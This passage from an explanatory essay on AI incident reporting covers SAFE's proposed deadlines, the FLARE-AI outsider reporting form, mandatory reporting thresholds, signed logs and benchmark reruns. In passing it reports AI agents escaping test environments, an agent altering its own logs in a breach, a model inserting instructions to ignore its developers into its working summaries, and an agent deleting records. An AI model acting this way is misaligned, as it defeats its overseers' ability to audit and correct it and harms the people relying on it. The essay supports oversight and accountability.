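| 72 hours | Notify customers of a credible exposure of their data |
| 4 business days | Send SAFE a confidential first report |
| 30 days | Publish a preliminary report, if security, legal and investigative constraints allow |
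| 90 days | Report on progress with repairs |

The Medicare case suggests that such deadlines, which start when a company identifies a breach, could speed up notification but not detection. OpenAI identified the breach in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, in an email to a public mailbox. Even if OpenAI had identified it on the last day of August, a deadline of four business days would have fallen on 4 September. But the deadline would not have shortened the two months before that, because the breach happened in June. OpenAI found it only because another incident had prompted a review of old records.

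Members would also have to preserve evidence, including prompts, records of the agent's steps, tool calls, identities, permissions and credentials. Boitano compared the software around the model, which can observe everything an agent does, to an aircraft's flight recorder. Keeping such records at scale looks feasible, since Uber runs a system that reconstructs the full chain of an agent's actions across more than 200,000 sessions a day (SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026)).

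In the clinic's case, the prompt would show that staff asked for a merge, the tool calls would show the deletion and its exact time, and the permissions would show that nothing required confirmation. Developers A and B could no longer dispute these facts. The eleven missed appointments would appear only in the clinic's diary, so an investigator would need the clinic's records too.

Preserved evidence can also be used against the company that keeps it. SAFE has no formal safe harbour, which would legally protect companies that disclose. TinyFish's *flight recorders without immunity* points out that regulators and injured parties would keep their legal rights under the draft, so a plaintiff could demand the same records in a lawsuit. A company that expects its records to embarrass it can avoid this by not joining. Nvidia's Julien Soriano told Axios there had been "very little pushback", but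 the companies that had joined the alliance were likely to be the most willing.

By 4 August the alliance had more than 120 members, but they did not include Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, according to SiliconANGLE. Without OpenAI and Anthropic, SAFE would have received no developer's report on the escapes from test environments just before the proposal. In early September, the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed SAFE as a request for comments, so its duties and deadlines are non-binding proposals. The alliance promises that no single vendor will control the findings, but it has not yet set up an independent body to hold the reports, the way NASA does with pilots' reports.

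### FLARE-AI and reports from outsiders

SAFE would rely mainly on member organisations, whereas anyone can file a report through FLARE-AI, the web form by Longpre and colleagues. FLARE-AI grew out of earlier work on how outsiders report flaws. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) called on developers to protect independent researchers and build shared reporting infrastructure.

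Suppose a contractor who maintains the clinic's computers finds that the agent sometimes deletes records when it should merge them. The form opens with three yes-or-no questions:

- Has the flaw already caused harm?
- Could someone with bad intentions use it?
- Does it involve child sexual abuse material?

A yes to the last question stops the report and directs the person to the proper authorities, because possessing the evidence may be a crime. The other answers determine which questions follow. The contractor must fill in six fields and can fill in up to 30. The contractor does not need to classify the event as an incident or a near miss, the choice on which Developers A and B differed.

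The form then produces a JSON-LD file, which the contractor can download without identifying themselves or leaving a copy on the server. The contractor chooses who receives it. If the report names both the agent and the model it runs on, a single submission could give Developers A and B the same account. They could still describe the event differently, but each would know that the other had the contractor's version.

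One possible recipient is the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which has long coordinated repairs of software flaws. Its experts review each report and, if warranted, arrange disclosure to every affected developer and vendor, according to Carnegie Mellon's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. They can also give the flaw a public identifier, which would let a program link reports from twenty clinics to one fault.

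So far this is mostly a design. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) describes the July release as a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. For other organisations, the form produces a report and a list of recipients. Longpre and colleagues present it as a tool for coordination, not legal compliance, so using it doesn't fulfil a developer's duties to the EU's AI Office.

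Outsiders can slant reports too (a rival could exaggerate a flaw, for example), and anonymity makes that less risky. The recipient's best defence is to try to reproduce the flaw, which wouldn't be possible with a past event. But agents behave unpredictably. If the clinic's agent deletes records in 2% of merges, a developer that tries 50 merges has a 36% chance of seeing no deletions. "Could not reproduce" means little without the number of attempts, so a shared form should have a field for that number.

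### Compulsory reports and clear thresholds

Neither SAFE nor FLARE-AI can compel a developer to report. GovAI recommends making reports mandatory, even for near misses. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) have argued for combining mandatory reports with voluntary ones and reports from the public.

The case for compulsion is largely that AI companies hold the evidence. Transluce, the research lab that found the attempts on the Canadian archive, reported that they resembled activity by OpenAI's agents but could not confidently attribute them to OpenAI. An investigator with a legal right to OpenAI's logs could probably have determined whether its agents were responsible. Australia learned of the Medicare breach only because OpenAI reported it. Testing before release cannot replace reports, because many risks appear only once people use a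 system, as Gailmard, Spence and colleagues observe in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*.

Voluntary disclosure also leaves the choice of cases to the company. In September 2026, OpenAI published six incidents and a new disclosure process. Any employee can now flag a case, but technical staff decide whether it becomes public (ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*). OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and cases needing minor investigation within twelve, though complex cases can take longer (Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*). The process is faster and more regular than before. But OpenAI warned that the six cases did not indicate how often its models misbehave, and outsiders cannot work that out from cases the company selected.

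Developers have good arguments for narrow, clearly defined thresholds. A law with penalties has to make clear in advance what companies must report, and lawmakers often fail at this. In 2022 Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents at critical infrastructure, but four years later the United States still had no settled definition of a reportable incident (Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026)). According to the same commentary, a proposed federal regime for frontier AI has this problem too, because liability depends on the undefined phrase "severe risk".

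A broad reporting duty could also overwhelm the regulator. If a company ran 200,000 agent sessions a day and its safeguards blocked one action in every thousand sessions, a rule that counted each blocked action as a near miss would produce 200 reports a day. Such a duty could also discourage companies from looking for problems as thoroughly as OpenAI did when it reviewed 50 petabytes of data.

Timing is a similar problem. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told reporters that some governments want to hear of an incident at once, while others want a deep analysis first. OpenAI supports common rules, preferably international ones, but did not commit to a deadline (The Straits Times).

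The objection about timing is the easiest for supporters of mandatory reporting to answer, because a law can require a short first report and a full one later, as the EU's rules do. Supporters can also reply that California's narrow threshold let the Hugging Face breach go unreported there, and that a threshold based on severity leaves companies to judge how severe their own incidents are. The objection about blocked actions is harder to answer, and a regulator would probably have to accept summaries or samples of them.

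Much of this dispute comes from confusing "narrow" with "clear". California's definition is narrow but unclear, because it relies on the developer's judgement of catastrophic risk. The test "an AI agent entered another organisation's system without authorisation" is much clearer, and it covers many small events. The most promising arrangement follows aviation in combining compulsory reports, with penalties, for events that meet a clear factual test and a protected confidential channel for near misses. The evidence for this arrangement comes from aviation, and nobody has yet tried it on AI developers.

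Australia plans to require a company whose agent goes rogue to tell both the organisation affected and the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency. The government hoped to introduce the legislation before the end of 2026 (ASPI's *Trump backs AI self-policing as Australia moves to mandate incident reports* (2026)). In the United States, by contrast, President Trump rejected new federal rules and signed a voluntary accord with leading AI companies that covers internal risk controls and external audits.

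### Signed logs

Preserved records are useful only if nobody has altered them, and the agent itself may alter them, as in the Hugging Face breach. A system that records an agent's actions therefore has to write to a place that the agent can't reach. In one of the cases that OpenAI disclosed in September, an unreleased model inserted instructions to itself into 27 of its own working summaries, including some to ignore its developers.

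A signed log also protects the record from the company. Software computes a hash (a short code) for each entry, and the calculation includes the code of the entry before it:

```
code 1 = hash(entry 1)
code 2 = hash(code 1 + entry 2)
code 3 = hash(code 2 + entry 3)
```

Each evening, the developer signs the latest code and sends it to an outside party, who learns nothing about the log's contents. If the developer later changes entry 1, every code after it changes, and the log no longer matches the code the outsider holds. *SCITT-Refusal-Events* (2026), a draft internet standard due to expire that August, proposed verifiable records of the requests a model refuses, which usually leave no trace an outsider can check.

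The signature proves only that an entry has not changed since the developer signed it. An employee can still sign a false entry, and some events may never be recorded. The method therefore works best for entries that software writes automatically, such as tool calls and their times.

### Reruns and re-marking

An independent evaluator can check a score by rerunning the test, if the developer allows access to the same model version. One rerun may not be enough. Suppose a developer runs a coding test ten times, averages about 0.25 and reports its best result, 0.31. Scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.03, and the developer has committed to a rerun score between 0.29 and 0.33. An honest developer whose model averages 0.31 would make the same commitment.

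| | Honest developer | Best of ten |
|---|---|---|
| One rerun falls within the range | 50% | 9% |
| Average of ten reruns falls within the range | 96% | Almost never |

A single rerun would wrongly put the honest developer in breach half the time. Ten reruns distinguish the two developers almost perfectly but cost ten times as much. An evaluator on a small budget could use fewer questions or a wider range, but would then miss milder exaggerations.

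Releasing every answer makes a score easier to check, because an outsider can re-mark the answers without access to the model. Suppose a developer has marked 60 wrong answers as correct on a 1,000-question test, which raises the model's score by 0.06. An auditor who re-marks 50 random answers has about a 95% chance of finding at least one of these errors.

Re-marking would not catch the developer that reported only its best run, because every answer in that run is genuine. The auditor needs to know how many runs took place, and the best sources for that are a signed log of evaluation runs or the bills for computing time.

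### Which fields an outsider can check

| Field | Possible check | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Start and end of an outage | Server logs of the affected organisation | The form must define "end" |
| Model version | Signed log of requests to the model | Depends on automatic logging |
| Benchmark score | Reruns, or re-marking of stored answers | Access to the model or its answers |
| Number of runs | Signed log of runs, computing bills | Runs outside the logged system |
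| Severity | Several disinterested people grade the same facts | They may value the harm differently |
| Cause | Replay of the event with one factor changed | Several changes may each prevent it |
| Intent | Internal messages, if investigators can get them | Often no record exists |

Two careful people with the records will usually agree on the answers to the first four fields. A developer that slants these answers runs a real risk of being caught if anyone else holds a copy of the records. For the last three fields, evidence can rule out some answers but seldom leaves only one.

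The question of cause is the clearest example. Suppose investigators copy the clinic's database and have the agent repeat the merge 100 times, and it deletes the records in four runs. They add a confirmation step, and the deletions stop. They then remove that step and substitute a different model, and the deletions stop again. The experiment is sound, but it supports both developers, because Developer A can point to the first change and Developer B to the second. Investigators can establish that either change would probably have prevented the loss, but somebody still has to decide who should have made one.

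Intent is even harder to establish, so SAFE's rule that it doesn't affect whether an event is reportable is sensible. Investigators can consider intent later, when they have the company's messages.

The authority could compute the severity grade from a published rule instead of leaving it to the filer. The form could ask Developer B for the length of the outage and the number of patients affected. To get a milder grade, Developer B would then have to report the six-hour outage as shorter than it was, and the clinic's server log would show the true length.
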